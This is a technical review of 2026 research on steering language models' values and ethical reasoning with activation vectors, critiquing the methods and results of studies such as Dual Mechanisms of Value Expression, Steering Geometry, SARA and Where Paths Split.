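To build vectors for Schwartz's values, researchers can collect examples from a model answering normally or from one told to hold a value. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) did both in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* and compared the resulting vectors.

The researchers gathered 26,334 real user questions that touch on Schwartz's values. The model answered each question twice, first with no system prompt and then with a system prompt such as "You value Stimulation" followed by a definition. GPT-4o-mini sorted both sets of answers into those that expressed the value and those that did not. For each set, the researchers averaged the activations over each answer's tokens and took the difference between the two groups' means. This gave an "intrinsic" vector from the answers without a system prompt and a "prompted" vector from the answers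 with one.

The two vectors for the same value pointed partly in the same direction. To find out what the rest of each vector does, the researchers removed from each the part that lay along the other:

v_rest = v − (v·u / u·u) u

where v is the vector they kept and u the one they removed. They then steered Qwen2.5-7B with all four vectors. The table shows the average change in the score of the target value, over ten values and five languages.

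| Vector | Ratings (1 to 6) | Free-text answers (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, with the prompted part removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, with the intrinsic part removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

The prompted vector raised the ratings more than the intrinsic one did, and it kept most of that effect even without the component the two vectors share. Han and colleagues attribute much of what distinguishes prompted vectors to a general tendency to follow instructions, which is not one of the ten values. The prompted vector had almost no advantage on free text, so looking only at the ratings would probably lead a researcher to overestimate how much it strengthens the value itself.

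The vectors came from English text, but the intrinsic ones still raised ratings by 1.37 points in Chinese and 1.29 in Korean, compared with 1.86 in English. So they don't depend on English spelling, though they could still depend on vocabulary. The researchers found that the parts unique to prompted vectors made the name of the value and its translations into other languages more likely.

### Testing the vectors against Schwartz's circle

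A vector that only promoted a value's name would have no obvious reason to respect the circle. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested whether value vectors do. They used an extended list of 20 values, spaced 18 degrees apart, and took the theory to predict that two values k steps apart have a similarity of

T = cos(18° × k)

This gives a predicted similarity of 0.95 for neighbouring values, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart, and −1 for opposites. They built a vector for each value from pairs of answers, one expressing the value and one neutral, and compared the similarities between the vectors with these predictions. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that more compatible values always had more similar vectors.

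| Method, on Qwen3.5-9B | Base model | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered activations | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Mean difference | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Optimised on outputs (three methods) | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

The three methods in the last row adjust the vector until the model gives the wanted answers, instead of subtracting activations. None of their correlations was statistically significant, yet they steered the target value about as well as the other methods. Success on the target value is therefore poor evidence that a vector has captured how that value relates to the other values.

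Even the best correlation, 0.51, leaves most of the variation unexplained. The p-values are extremely small, but they seem to treat the 190 pairs of values as independent when the pairs come from only 20 vectors. The correlations were also weaker in the instruction-tuned models, which are the versions most people use. Rewording all the questions and answers did not remove the difference between the methods, so the wording of the examples probably did not cause it.

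Han and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different method. For each of the ten values, they took the direction that its intrinsic and prompted vectors share, and plotted these directions in two dimensions. The directions formed clusters that matched Schwartz's four broader groups of values. When they plotted the directions in which the two vectors differ, Schwartz's circular arrangement of the values did not appear. This supports the idea that the shared part reflects more of the value itself, and the remainder more of how the researcher elicited it.

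Neither result rules out a large component that all value vectors share. Abootorabi and colleagues subtract the average of the 20 vectors before measuring similarity, because a shared component could hide the circle. The test therefore measures only how the vectors differ from one another.

The same problem affects their test of behaviour. They steered toward each value in turn, measured how often the model chose answers that expressed each of the other 19, and subtracted each vector's average effect. After this correction, compatible values tended to gain and opposed values to lose with the mean difference and similar methods. Suppose a benevolence vector raises universalism by 10 points and achievement by 4. If its average effect is 7, the corrected figures are +3 and −3, so achievement appears to fall even though it rose. The correction is reasonable for comparing methods, but it removes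 the average effect, which someone steering a model would also get.

### Raising a value and lowering it

In Gemma 4, a negative dose didn't lower a value as much as a positive dose raised it. Adding the loyalty vector raised loyalty by 5.7 points, but subtracting it also raised loyalty, to 1.0 point above the baseline.

The most detailed evidence on this asymmetry comes from prompting. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) told ten models to answer as someone who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects something. As an additional test, they tried activation steering on one model, Qwen3-32B, but it gave limited control.

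To measure how strongly an answer expresses a value, they avoided asking another model for a score. Different models gave such different scores to the same text that 48% of texts changed between positive and negative depending on which model did the scoring. The researchers instead built a collection of texts with known intensities from −10 to 10. For justice, a text about reporting a college cheater has a score of 4.1. A judge model ranks the new answer among five of these texts, three times with different texts, and a statistical model finds the score that best fits the rankings. If there were only one comparison text, the probability that the judge ranks answer x above text a would be

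P(x above a) = e^θₓ / (e^θₓ + e^θₐ)

where θ is the intensity of each. With ranking, 29% of texts still changed sign between judges, so the method is better than direct scoring but far from exact.

Prompting reliably raised hedonism scores, but lowering them was difficult. Security scores started high, so they mostly fell. Conformity scores hardly moved either way. When Kim and colleagues prompted models to reject conformity, the average score was still 4.7. It fell to −1.7 when they prompted against the two narrower values that make up conformity, which concern following rules and getting along with others. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet were hard to push away from benevolence and universalism, while Grok 4 and Gemma 3 moved a long way in both directions.

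Starting near the top of the scale explains some of this, and safety training probably explains some more, because refusals became more common as the prompts became more negative. Both would also affect a steering vector, so an experiment that reports only positive doses can miss the effects of negative ones, which a user might also want.

### From ratings to free text and choices

Stated attitudes may not match decisions, and two of the five studies measured only ratings.

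| Study | Ratings | Free text | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | yes | yes, including dilemmas | actions in text games |
| Yu and colleagues | yes | no | no |
| Andersen and Dichas | yes | no | no |
| Abootorabi and colleagues | no | no | one of two written answers |
| Kim and colleagues | no | yes | opinion surveys, with prompts only |

The free-text results suggest that steering has a smaller effect than the ratings indicate. The intrinsic vector moved ratings by about 35% of their scale but scores for written answers by only about 10% of theirs. The two scales are not strictly comparable, and Han and colleagues chose the layer and dose by their effect on the ratings, which favors a larger effect there.

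Free-text answers have their own difficulty, because the reasons can express a value that the decision doesn't follow. Kim and colleagues told models to strongly reject the well-being of people close to them, then asked whether to donate money or keep it for a luxury. Most models chose to keep it, but Qwen3-32B chose to donate it and justified this as going against the interests of those it cared about. Its reasoning reflects the prompt, but its decision is the one a generous person would make.

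Dilemmas come closer to testing decisions. Han and colleagues wrote situations in which two values conflict, and asked GPT-4o-mini whether the steered or the unsteered answer gave more priority to the target value. Both kinds of vector made the model favour the target value. But an answer can win this comparison by mentioning the value more often. GPT-4o-mini had also sorted the answers used to make the vectors, so any consistent error in how it identifies a value could affect both the vector and the score.

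The test on MACHIAVELLI avoids most of these problems. MACHIAVELLI is a collection of text adventure games in which the model chooses what a character does, and the benchmark records how often it seeks power or harms others. Steering toward power increased both power-seeking and ethical violations, and steering toward benevolence decreased both. Vectors that only made the model talk more about values would be unlikely to change its choices in opposite directions. But the comparison covers only two of the ten values, and they are on opposite sides of the circle, where vectors should be easiest to tell apart.

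## Steering arguments and verdicts toward utilitarianism or duty with one vector

When a model answers a moral dilemma, steering can change the option it picks, the argument it gives, or both. In an early attempt to steer a model between utilitarianism and Kantian duty, the example answers differed only in the argument.

### SARA: new reasons for the same verdict

*Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models* (Tlaie, 2024) used Gemma-2B, a small Google model with 18 layers. The model responds to a dilemma about whether someone who discovers that a parent has committed a crime should protect the parent or report the crime.

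Tlaie's method, SARA (similarity-based activation steering with repulsion and attraction), multiplies the model's existing activations in four steps rather than adding a vector to them.

1. Run the model on three texts and record the activations at one layer. The texts are the dilemma, a sentence to attract the model toward and a sentence to repel it from. For Kantian steering, the attracting sentence says that only moral duties matter, whatever the consequences, and the repelling sentence says the reverse.
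2. Reduce the three sets of activations to the same size, since the texts have different lengths. SARA does this with singular value decomposition, which rewrites a table of numbers as a sum of patterns ordered from largest to smallest, and keeps only the largest.
3. Compute how similar the dilemma's activations are to those of the attracting sentence (s₁) and the repelling sentence (s₂).
4. Multiply the dilemma's activations by 1 + λ, where λ = s₁ − s₂.

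If s₁ is 0.7 and s₂ is 0.4, the factor is 1.3. Utilitarian steering swaps the two sentences, so the factor becomes 0.7. Each kind of steering weakens what the other amplifies by the same amount. The formula also has no coefficient for adjusting the steering strength.

The second step is the hardest to justify because SARA compares the largest patterns of one text with the largest patterns of another, which may not represent the same thing. The decomposition also leaves the sign of each pattern arbitrary, and flipping a sign can change the similarity.

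In Tlaie's example, the unsteered model and both steered versions recommend reporting the parent. The Kantian version argues more from duty and the utilitarian version more from consequences. The example therefore gives no evidence that steering changed the decision. This doesn't count against SARA, because a utilitarian and a Kantian could both report the parent.

Tlaie repeated the test at every layer, collecting five answers each time. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus then assigned each answer to one of eight ethical schools, including act utilitarianism, rule utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. Utilitarian steering produced more answers labeled utilitarian, and Kantian steering produced more labeled as based on duty and other prior values. The effect was clearer in early and late layers than in the middle ones. Activation addition with the same two sentences produced fewer answers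 with the target label and more with unwanted labels.

These labels are noisy. Even without steering, repeated answers to the same question often received different labels, and every model that Tlaie tested scored below 60% on consistency.

They also hide an important result. Suppose a grader scored an answer's utilitarian and duty-based content separately, each from 0 to 10.

| | Utilitarian content | Duty content | Single label |
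|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 4 | 5 | Deontology |
| Steered | 8 | 7 | Utilitarianism |

Utilitarian and deontological content both increased, but counting labels gives one more utilitarian answer and one fewer deontological answer. Steering that made the model argue more about ethics in general could therefore look like a move from one theory to the other. To detect this, a researcher has to score every answer for both theories, and preferably also try the rival theory's vector, as Xu and Sun do.

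### Two halves of utilitarianism, and two ways to ask

A questionnaire can measure agreement with utilitarianism more finely than a label can. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale has nine statements, some about instrumental harm (harming some people to help more) and the rest about impartial beneficence (giving everyone's welfare equal weight). A utilitarian accepts both, but people and models can accept one without the other.

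A hackathon team tested the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 on this scale and on a longer benchmark based on it. The models usually scored between 2 and 3 on instrumental harm, compared with an average of about 4 for people, where 1 means strong disagreement and 7 means strong agreement.

The team then steered the models with sparse-autoencoder features, beginning with the ten most closely related to the word "moral". Llama 3.3 was harder to steer than Llama 3.1. Even with 59 features, found through words such as "altruism", "greater good" and "dignity", Llama 3.3's answers on instrumental harm changed less than its answers on impartial beneficence. A combined utilitarianism score could therefore rise because a model became more impartial, even if it remained just as opposed to harming one person to save several. The features' labels were also a poor guide to their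 effects.

However, the resistance to instrumental harm depended on the wording. One statement says that it is permissible to humiliate someone publicly if this stops that person from harming countless innocent people. The team also wrote the opposite statement, that it is morally necessary to risk the harm rather than humiliate the person, and reversed its scoring so that a high score still meant accepting instrumental harm. Anyone who rejects the first statement should accept the second.

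Most of Llama 3.3's scores went from low to high, and the model became easier to steer. A tendency to disagree with unpleasant statements could produce the change in scores. If a model answers 2 to both versions, reverse-scoring turns the second answer into a 6, so the model appears to oppose instrumental harm in one version and strongly favour it in the other. A vector that strengthened or weakened this tendency would also change the utilitarianism score, in opposite directions for the two versions.

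Prompt wording has a similar effect on unsteered models facing the trolley problem, where pulling a lever kills one person and saves five. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) re-examines an earlier finding that GPT-4o gave few utilitarian answers. With the prompt rewritten to remove its slanted framing and make a memorised answer less likely, GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer 99% to 100% of the time, and the three other OpenAI models did much the same. Steering could hardly have raised GPT-4o's rate on the rewritten prompt.

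### Separating the question from the verdict

Shi varied question wording as part of the experiment, writing two kinds of question about everyday situations from three existing collections. A rule question states a norm, such as being careful around unfamiliar animals, and asks whether an action is acceptable given that norm. A consequence question asks whether an action is acceptable given its effects on those involved.

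The correct answer is "acceptable" for half of the questions of each kind and "unacceptable" for the other half. Without this balance, a probe that seemed to detect rules might only detect strictness. The dataset has 1,452 examples: 720 for training, 240 for validation, 240 for testing, 32 handwritten questions with new phrasings, and 220 legal questions that Shi does not use in her results.

In each of three models, she trained one probe to distinguish rule questions from consequence questions and another to distinguish the two correct answers. She took each probe's weights as a direction. The table shows how closely an activation's position along each direction correlates with the type of question and the correct answer.

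| Model | First direction and question type | First direction and correct answer | Second direction and correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.899 | 0.025 | 0.856 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.875 | 0.002 | 0.888 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.978 | 0.007 | 0.909 |

Positions along the two directions are almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of at most 0.03 in absolute value. Shi concludes that the models do not place rules and prohibitions on a single scale of strictness. That seems right, but the balanced design makes a low correlation likely. In a balanced dataset, the correct answer does not help predict the question type, so a probe fitted to predict the type will tend not to use the answer.

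To test whether the directions affect the model's judgment, she steered Qwen at layer 10 and measured

L = log P(acceptable) − log P(unacceptable)

P(acceptable) is the total probability of "acceptable" and "yes", with or without a capital letter, and P(unacceptable) is the same for "unacceptable" and "no". On 59% of the test questions, Qwen gave "acceptable" a probability below 10%. In that range, even strong steering barely changes the probability but clearly changes L. If Qwen could answer only with these four words, raising L by 2 would raise a probability of 5% to about 28%.

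Adding the first direction at a dose of 60, about 14% of the typical length of the model's state, raised L by 2.03 for rule questions whose correct answer was "acceptable" and by 2.88 for those whose correct answer was "unacceptable". A dose of −60 lowered L for consequence questions by 0.64 and 1.38, respectively. At a dose of 40, the average absolute change in L was 1.72. Two random vectors of the same length produced changes of 0.78 and 0.64, so roughly 40% of the effect could come from disturbing the model in any direction.

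The remaining effect may have little to do with rules or consequences. Shi notes that a positive dose raised L for all four groups of questions and attributes this to an association between rules and permission that the model learned in training. A researcher who wanted more consequence-based reasoning would instead get a model that rates more things as acceptable.

It is also somewhat unclear which way the direction points. Shi describes a positive dose as steering toward consequences, which does not fit her explanation that rules are associated with permission. For rule questions whose correct answer is "acceptable", the main result is a change of +2.03, but a separate analysis of different layers gives −1.08 at layer 10 with a dose of 60.

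Steering raised Qwen's accuracy on 240 test questions from 0.613 to 0.650, a gain of about nine correct answers. Eight of these came from the 60 consequence questions whose correct answer is "acceptable", where the number correct rose from 11 to 19. A general push toward "acceptable" would help most on those questions, since Qwen usually answered them "unacceptable" before steering.

Shi's main evidence against this explanation comes from ten handwritten pairs of questions, one of each kind, with opposite correct answers. In one pair, a doctor has a single dose of a rare medicine. A 70-year-old was first on the waiting list, and a 10-year-old also needs it. Giving the dose to the 70-year-old counts as acceptable when the question cites a first-come-first-served rule, but unacceptable when it says the child would gain about 60 more years of life.

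After steering, Qwen answered seven of the ten rule questions correctly, up from four. Its answers to the ten consequence questions, eight of which were correct, did not change, although L rose by an average of 2.61. Shi argues that a general push toward acceptance would have changed answers to both kinds of question.

That doesn't follow. In the doctor example, the correct answer to the rule question is "acceptable", so a general push toward "acceptable" would correct mistakes there. On the consequence question, it would cause mistakes only if it were strong enough to overcome a confident "unacceptable". Shi herself suggests that the model was too confident on the consequence questions for steering to change its answer. With ten questions of each kind, the 95% interval for steered accuracy on rule questions runs from 35% to 91%.

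### What the two directions detect

Shi also used the 32 handwritten questions to test whether the first probe detects a type of reasoning or only the phrases in the templates. On the ordinary test questions, the probe and simple classifiers that used only word frequencies were all 100% accurate. On the handwritten questions, which are phrased differently, the probe fell to 59.4% and the word-frequency classifiers to 50% or below. A short list of hand-picked keywords reached 75%.

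The probe therefore learned only a little more than the wording of the templates. On neutral prompts, which don't suggest an approach, an activation's position along the first direction had almost no correlation (−0.056) with the kind of reasoning the model then used. Rewriting a consequence question as a rule question changed L by about as much as steering did, as one would expect if the direction represents the wording of a question.

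For these reasons Shi avoids calling her directions "deontological" and "utilitarian". Her questions do not test some of the theories' commitments, such as acting only on principles that everyone could follow, or adding up welfare across people. She writes that a model that separates the two kinds of question has distinguished two ways of being asked but has not adopted a moral theory.

In a rule question about the murderer at the door, the model would be given the rule that lying is wrong and have to say whether it may lie. But a Kantian first has to work out whether the rule applies, and a model can follow a supplied rule perfectly without being able to do that.

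### Steering a chain of reasoning

Models often reason through several steps before giving a verdict, and they may not use the same theory throughout. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) asked models to reason in four steps: identify the issue, consider intentions and context, consider several perspectives, and reach a judgment. At each step, another model divided 100 points among Kantian deontology, act utilitarianism, virtue ethics and two theories that base morality on agreement.

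In GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, the leading theory changed in 55% to 58% of transitions between consecutive steps. Only 16% to 18% of the chains kept the same leading theory throughout. Many of these changes may be small, because the leading theory typically received about 35 of the 100 points. If one step scores 30 for utilitarianism and 28 for duty, and the next step reverses those scores, the leading theory counts as having changed. Because the points always add up to 100, one theory can gain points only if another loses them. *Where Paths Split* (2026), which steers toward a chosen balance of utilitarianism and deontology, likewise uses two weights that add up to 1.

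A plain instruction was enough to keep a model on one theory. When the researchers told the three models to reason only as utilitarians, utilitarianism led in 95.8% of steps. Deontology led in 97.5% when they gave the equivalent instruction for it. But in a separate test of six OpenAI models, restricting them to one theory lowered accuracy from 60.8% to 53.4%.

For steering, Huang and colleagues took chains of reasoning in which utilitarianism was the leading theory overall and computed

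v = mean activation of consistent chains − mean activation of drifting chains

Consistent chains kept the same leading theory throughout, and drifting chains changed it at least once. Both groups are mostly utilitarian, so subtracting one from the other removes much of what makes them utilitarian. If the vector represents anything in particular, it probably represents staying with one theory more than it represents utilitarianism.

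The researchers used this vector in two ways. In the first, they added it to stored activations from 30 chains at each of 14 layers, without running the model, and used each layer's probe to predict the leading theory. The predicted changes of theory fell by up to 6.7% in Llama and 8.9% in Qwen.

These figures do not show that steering made the reasoning more consistent. Adding v to an activation changes a linear probe's raw scores by a fixed amount, determined by v and the probe's weights, regardless of what the model would have done next. Huang and colleagues treat the figures as an upper limit on the real effect and note that a 6.7% reduction in such a small sample is about two steps.

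In the second test, they added the vector while the models generated their reasoning. They measured accuracy on the benchmark questions separately for those that had originally produced consistent chains and those that had produced drifting ones.

| Model | Dose | Accuracy, consistent | Accuracy, drifting | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0 | 62.3% | 61.0% | +1.3 |
| Llama | 4 | 63.0% | 67.1% | −4.1 |
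| Llama | 10 | 64.7% | 64.9% | −0.2 |
| Qwen | 0 | 54.6% | 51.8% | +2.8 |
| Qwen | 4 | 64.8% | 61.3% | +3.5 |
| Qwen | 5 | 62.2% | 58.3% | +4.0 |

Steering increased the advantage of consistent chains in Qwen and eliminated or reversed it in Llama. Qwen's accuracy also rose by about ten points in both groups at a dose of 4. But the researchers rounded the numbers in the steered models to four bits to save memory and did not round those in the unsteered models. They had no unsteered four-bit run to compare with, so the rounding could account for some of the difference. They also tested on the same 500 chains per model that they had used to build the vectors. Accuracy also does not measure whether the steered models argued more like utilitarians.

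### Steering the response to context

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) steers how much a new detail changes a model's verdict, a narrower target than an ethical theory. Each scenario in its dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, offers a choice between following and breaking a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader.

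The researchers wrote up to three variations of each of 302 scenarios. The first spells out the benefit of breaking the rule, such as preventing a greater loss of life. The second describes the victims' distress. The third replaces strangers with people close to the decision-maker, for example by changing a group of hostages to "your family". The researchers averaged each model's choices over different question formats, both orders of the options and repeated runs.

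Nearly all of the 22 models became more likely to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Spelling out the consequences had the largest average effect on the models. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, close relationships had the largest effect, at 12.2 points, and consequences the smallest, at 8.3.

Only the first of the three variations directly emphasises a utilitarian reason. The third should make little difference to a utilitarian, who gives a relative's life the same weight as a stranger's. More rule-breaking therefore does not necessarily mean more utilitarianism, even when a Kantian would defend the rule.

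Sauter and Schirmer built a vector for each variation in Llama-3.1-8B. For every scenario, they subtracted the activation for the original from the activation for the variation, then took a weighted average:

v = Σ wᵢ(aᵢ′ − aᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

Here aᵢ′ is the activation with the added context and aᵢ is the activation without it. The weight wᵢ is how much the context raised the model's probability of breaking the rule, or zero if the context did not raise it. After adding the vector, the researchers rescaled the model's state to its original length.

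They tested doses from −5 to 5 on 32 new scenarios. A positive dose strengthened the effect of context and a negative one weakened it. With the emotional vector, each unit of dose changed the probability of breaking the rule by about 2.6 percentage points. At a dose of 5, all three vectors had a larger effect than a system prompt that asked the model to pay attention to the same kind of context. At −5, all but the consequences vector had a larger effect than a prompt telling the model to ignore the context. Steering lowered scores on tests of knowledge, language and ethics by 1 to 3 percentage points.

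Sauter and Schirmer describe this as control over the model's sensitivity to context. But the vectors had nearly the same effects on the original scenarios, which do not contain the extra context.

| Vector | Change per unit of dose, with context | Change per unit of dose, without context |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 2.2 points | 2.5 points |
| Emotion | 2.6 points | 2.8 points |
| Relationships | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |

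Sauter and Schirmer treat the second column as a simulation of the missing context, but it also suggests that the vectors make the model more likely to break rules in general. At a dose of 5, the consequences vector raises the probability of breaking the rule by about 11 points when the scenario mentions the benefits and 12.5 points when it does not. Sensitivity to context ordinarily means the difference between the two versions, which would barely change if both were steered. It appears to grow in the main experiment because Sauter and Schirmer steer only the version with the context and compare it with the unsteered original.

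This would matter for the uses they propose, where a legal assistant might need less sensitivity to context and a personal assistant might need more. Steering at a constant strength would affect every request, including those with no emotional or family details. The legal assistant would become stricter about rules in general, and the personal assistant would become more willing to break them for anyone.

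## Setting a chosen balance between two ethical theories

The same steering strength can mean different things in different models, and Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci wanted a setting that people could interpret. *Where Paths Split* appeared at the ACL conference on language processing in July 2026. In its method, the user requests a balance, such as 70% utilitarianism and 30% deontology, and a formula calculates what to add to the model's state at each token.

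The researchers first built a switch, called Convergent-Divergent Routing, that suppresses one theory or the other. They then recorded the model's states with each theory suppressed and used these states to build a dial that sets the balance between the two.

### Blocking the path to one theory

In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network with thousands of units processes each token separately. The switch relies on layers where the model uses the same heads for both theories but different feed-forward units.

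Yuan and colleagues found the heads by training a probe on each head's output. They used the deontology and utilitarianism parts of the ETHICS benchmark, with prompts that named the theory. For Llama 2, they counted a head as relevant to a theory if its probe's predictions had a rank correlation above 0.40 with the correct answers on held-out questions. Like the ETHICS probes of Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, these probes predict the correct answers, not which theory the model is applying. A head could therefore qualify for both theories just because its output reflects how good or bad a situation is.

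The researchers found the units without any examples. A model has a list of numbers for every possible next token, and it compares these lists with its final state to decide how probable each token is. They took the list v for the first token of "deontology" and compared it with the input weights w of every unit:

score = w · v

A high score means the unit's input changes a lot when the state moves in the direction of the word. In Llama 2, the deontology units were those that scored at least half a standard deviation above their layer's average. The researchers chose the utilitarianism units the same way.

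This selection is less informative than it sounds. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 31% of units will pass such a threshold for any word. In Llama 2, 30.6% of units passed for utilitarianism and 30.3% for deontology, so an unrelated word would probably have selected about as many. About 10% of all units passed for both theories, while two random selections of those sizes would share about 9%.

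A layer qualifies as a branch point if at least one head is relevant to both theories and the two sets of units differ enough. The researchers measured the overlap between the sets by dividing the number of units in both by the number in at least one. The result had to be below a threshold, which they set to 1, so any two sets that were not identical passed. Every layer with a shared head therefore qualified, which in Llama 2 meant 25 of the 32 layers. The edits are local in that they change only some of the units in each layer, but they affect most of the layers.

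If the user wants utilitarianism, the program computes the units' activations twice in every qualifying layer, once normally and once without the shared heads. Units that belong only to the deontology set get the value computed without the shared heads, and all other units keep their normal value. As a simplified example, if a deontology unit has an input of 5, and 3 of that comes from the shared heads, its input falls to 2. The unit still receives information from other heads and earlier layers, so this reduces deontology's influence but doesn't eliminate it.

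The table shows how often three models relied on utilitarianism rather than deontology in everyday dilemmas, measured by the probability that they named utilitarianism in their answer.

| Model | No steering | Deontology blocked | Utilitarianism blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 62.5% | 83.5% | 19.6% |
| Vicuna 1.5 (7B) | 80.9% | 61.0% | 15.5% |
| Yi 1.5 (6B) | 58.1% | 89.1% | 15.8% |

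Blocking deontology should have made Vicuna more utilitarian, but its utilitarian score fell 20 points below the unsteered model's. Yuan and colleagues describe this as a milder response at the utilitarian end and conclude that the switch works reliably in all three models, even though Vicuna's score moved in the wrong direction.

Both settings made Vicuna less utilitarian, so part of the effect seems not to depend on which theory the researchers block. The two settings still differ by 45 points, so the rest of the effect does depend on the theory. The researchers did not block the same number of randomly chosen units as a control, which would have helped to separate the two parts.

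### Common Spatial Patterns

To build a control for the balance between utilitarianism and deontology, the researchers ran up to 14,167 everyday dilemmas through each model twice, once with each theory blocked. In every qualifying layer, they recorded the residual stream after the feed-forward network and averaged it over the tokens of the answer. This gave them one group of "utilitarian" states and one group of "deontological" states per layer.

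Yuan and colleagues then used Common Spatial Patterns, a technique from research on brain signals, instead of subtracting one group's average from the other's as most of the studies above would. *Optimizing Spatial Filters for Robust EEG Single-Trial Analysis* (Blankertz, Tomioka and colleagues, 2008) describes how the technique helps a computer tell whether someone is imagining moving their left hand or their right. Imagining a movement weakens a rhythm in the part of the brain that controls that hand, but each electrode on the scalp picks up a mixture of signals from many places. The technique therefore computes a weighted combination of the electrodes' signals that varies a lot during one kind of imagined movement and very little during the other.

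In a language model, the entries of the state take the place of the electrodes. Let S_U and S_D be the covariance matrices of the utilitarian and deontological states. The variance of the utilitarian states along a direction w is wᵀS_U w, and the technique looks for the w that maximises

(wᵀ S_U w) / (wᵀ S_D w)

The solutions satisfy S_U w = λ S_D w, where λ is the value of this ratio. The researchers scaled the solution with the largest λ to length 1 and called it u, the utilitarian direction. They used the solution with the smallest λ as d, the deontological direction.

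Suppose each state consists of two numbers, which have variances of 4 and 1 in the utilitarian states and 1 and 4 in the deontological states. If the two numbers are uncorrelated in both groups, the ratio of utilitarian to deontological variance is 4 along (1, 0) and 0.25 along (0, 1), so u = (1, 0) and d = (0, 1).

The researchers subtracted each group's average before computing the covariances, so the averages don't affect the result. If the groups had very different averages but varied in the same way around them, a mean difference would separate them easily and Common Spatial Patterns would find nothing. Utilitarian answers vary a lot along the direction u compared with deontological answers, but it isn't obvious that moving a state along u should make an answer more utilitarian.

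The sign of u is also arbitrary, because if w solves the equation then so does −w. The sign doesn't matter in the brain research of Blankertz and colleagues, because they use the power of the filtered signal, which is the same for both signs. But steering along −u has the opposite effect to steering along u, and the equations in *Where Paths Split* do not determine which to use. The case for using these directions therefore has to come from the experiments.

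### Calculating the smallest edit

At each token, the method computes a score for each theory from the model's state h:

s_U = k u·h and s_D = k d·h

The constant k sets the scale, and the researchers used k = 1. They convert the scores into shares that add up to 1:

utilitarian share = e^s_U / (e^s_U + e^s_D)

Let r be the utilitarian weight that the user requests, so that deontology gets 1 − r. Dividing the deontological share by the utilitarian one gives e^(s_D − s_U), which has to equal (1 − r)/r. Taking logarithms gives

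s_D − s_U = log((1 − r)/r)

Now write a for d − u and Δ for the edit. The edited state h + Δ has to satisfy

k a·(h + Δ) = log((1 − r)/r)

Many edits would do this. But any part of Δ that is perpendicular to a makes the edit longer without changing a·Δ, so the shortest edit is a multiple of a. Solving for that multiple gives the formula that Yuan and colleagues call Dual Logit Calibration:

Δ = [(1/k) log((1 − r)/r) − a·h] / (a·a) × a

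Suppose k = 1, a·h = 0.4 and a·a = 2, as it is when u and d are perpendicular. The utilitarian share before the edit is 1/(1 + e^0.4), or about 0.40. If the user requests 0.7, a·h must become log(0.3/0.7) = −0.847, a change of −0.847 − 0.4 = −1.247. Dividing this change by a·a gives −0.624, so the edit is −0.624a, which moves the state away from d and toward u.

The formula fails when the user requests 0% or 100%, because the logarithm becomes infinite. The researchers therefore add a small number ε to both weights before dividing. With r = 1, an ε of 0.001 gives a target of −6.9, and an ε of 0.000001 gives −13.8. A request for 100% utilitarianism therefore produces strong steering, but its exact strength depends on the choice of ε, which is unrelated to ethics.

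The method finds two directions, but every edit lies along the single vector a. Unlike ordinary steering, it varies the size of the edit from token to token so that a·h always ends up at the same value. This removes any information about the dilemma that the model represented along a. For example, if a·h had depended on whether lying to the murderer at the door would still save the friend, it would no longer do so after the edit.

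The derivation guarantees only that the internal scores match the requested balance, so a model with an internal share of 0.7 may not give utilitarian answers 70% of the time.

### How closely the answers matched the request

The researchers tested this on 495 dilemmas from AITA, a collection of Reddit stories in which people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4o mini had shortened the stories. The three models date from 2023 and 2024 and have 6 to 7 billion parameters. In many newer models, unlike these three, groups of attention heads share some of their computations. Yuan and colleagues expect the search for shared heads would need changes for those models.

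They requested utilitarian weights from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 and compared the full method with three others. The first and simplest was a prompt stating the two weights. The second edited only the attention heads whose outputs best predicted the ETHICS answers. The third edited a single layer, using directions derived from answers to prompts that named a theory. The second and third methods also used Dual Logit Calibration to set the steering strength. The table shows the average difference between the requested and measured percentages over the eleven settings.

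| Method | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.2 points | 4.7 points |
| Single layer, directions from prompts | 9.7 points | 16.3 points |
| Most predictive heads | 10.7 points | 16.0 points |
| Weights stated in the prompt | 15.1 points | 17.4 points |

Llama 2 followed the requested balances closely, with no error above 5 points. The full method had an average error of 8.6 points in Yi, where a request for an even balance produced 70% utilitarian answers. Vicuna needed an extra step because the dial alone did not separate requests above 50% from requests below it. The researchers first used the switch to favour whichever theory had the larger weight, then applied the dial.

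The prompt did change which theory the model applied, despite its large errors. In Llama 2, a request for 80% utilitarianism produced 99%, and a request for 20% produced less than 1%. The effect was almost all-or-nothing. A prompt that produced 0% for every request below 50%, 50% at the midpoint, and 100% above it would have an average error of 18 points. But the prompt told the model to settle close cases in favour of the theory with the higher weight, and each answer could name only one theory. A model that named utilitarianism every time at a weight of 80% may have been following these instructions.

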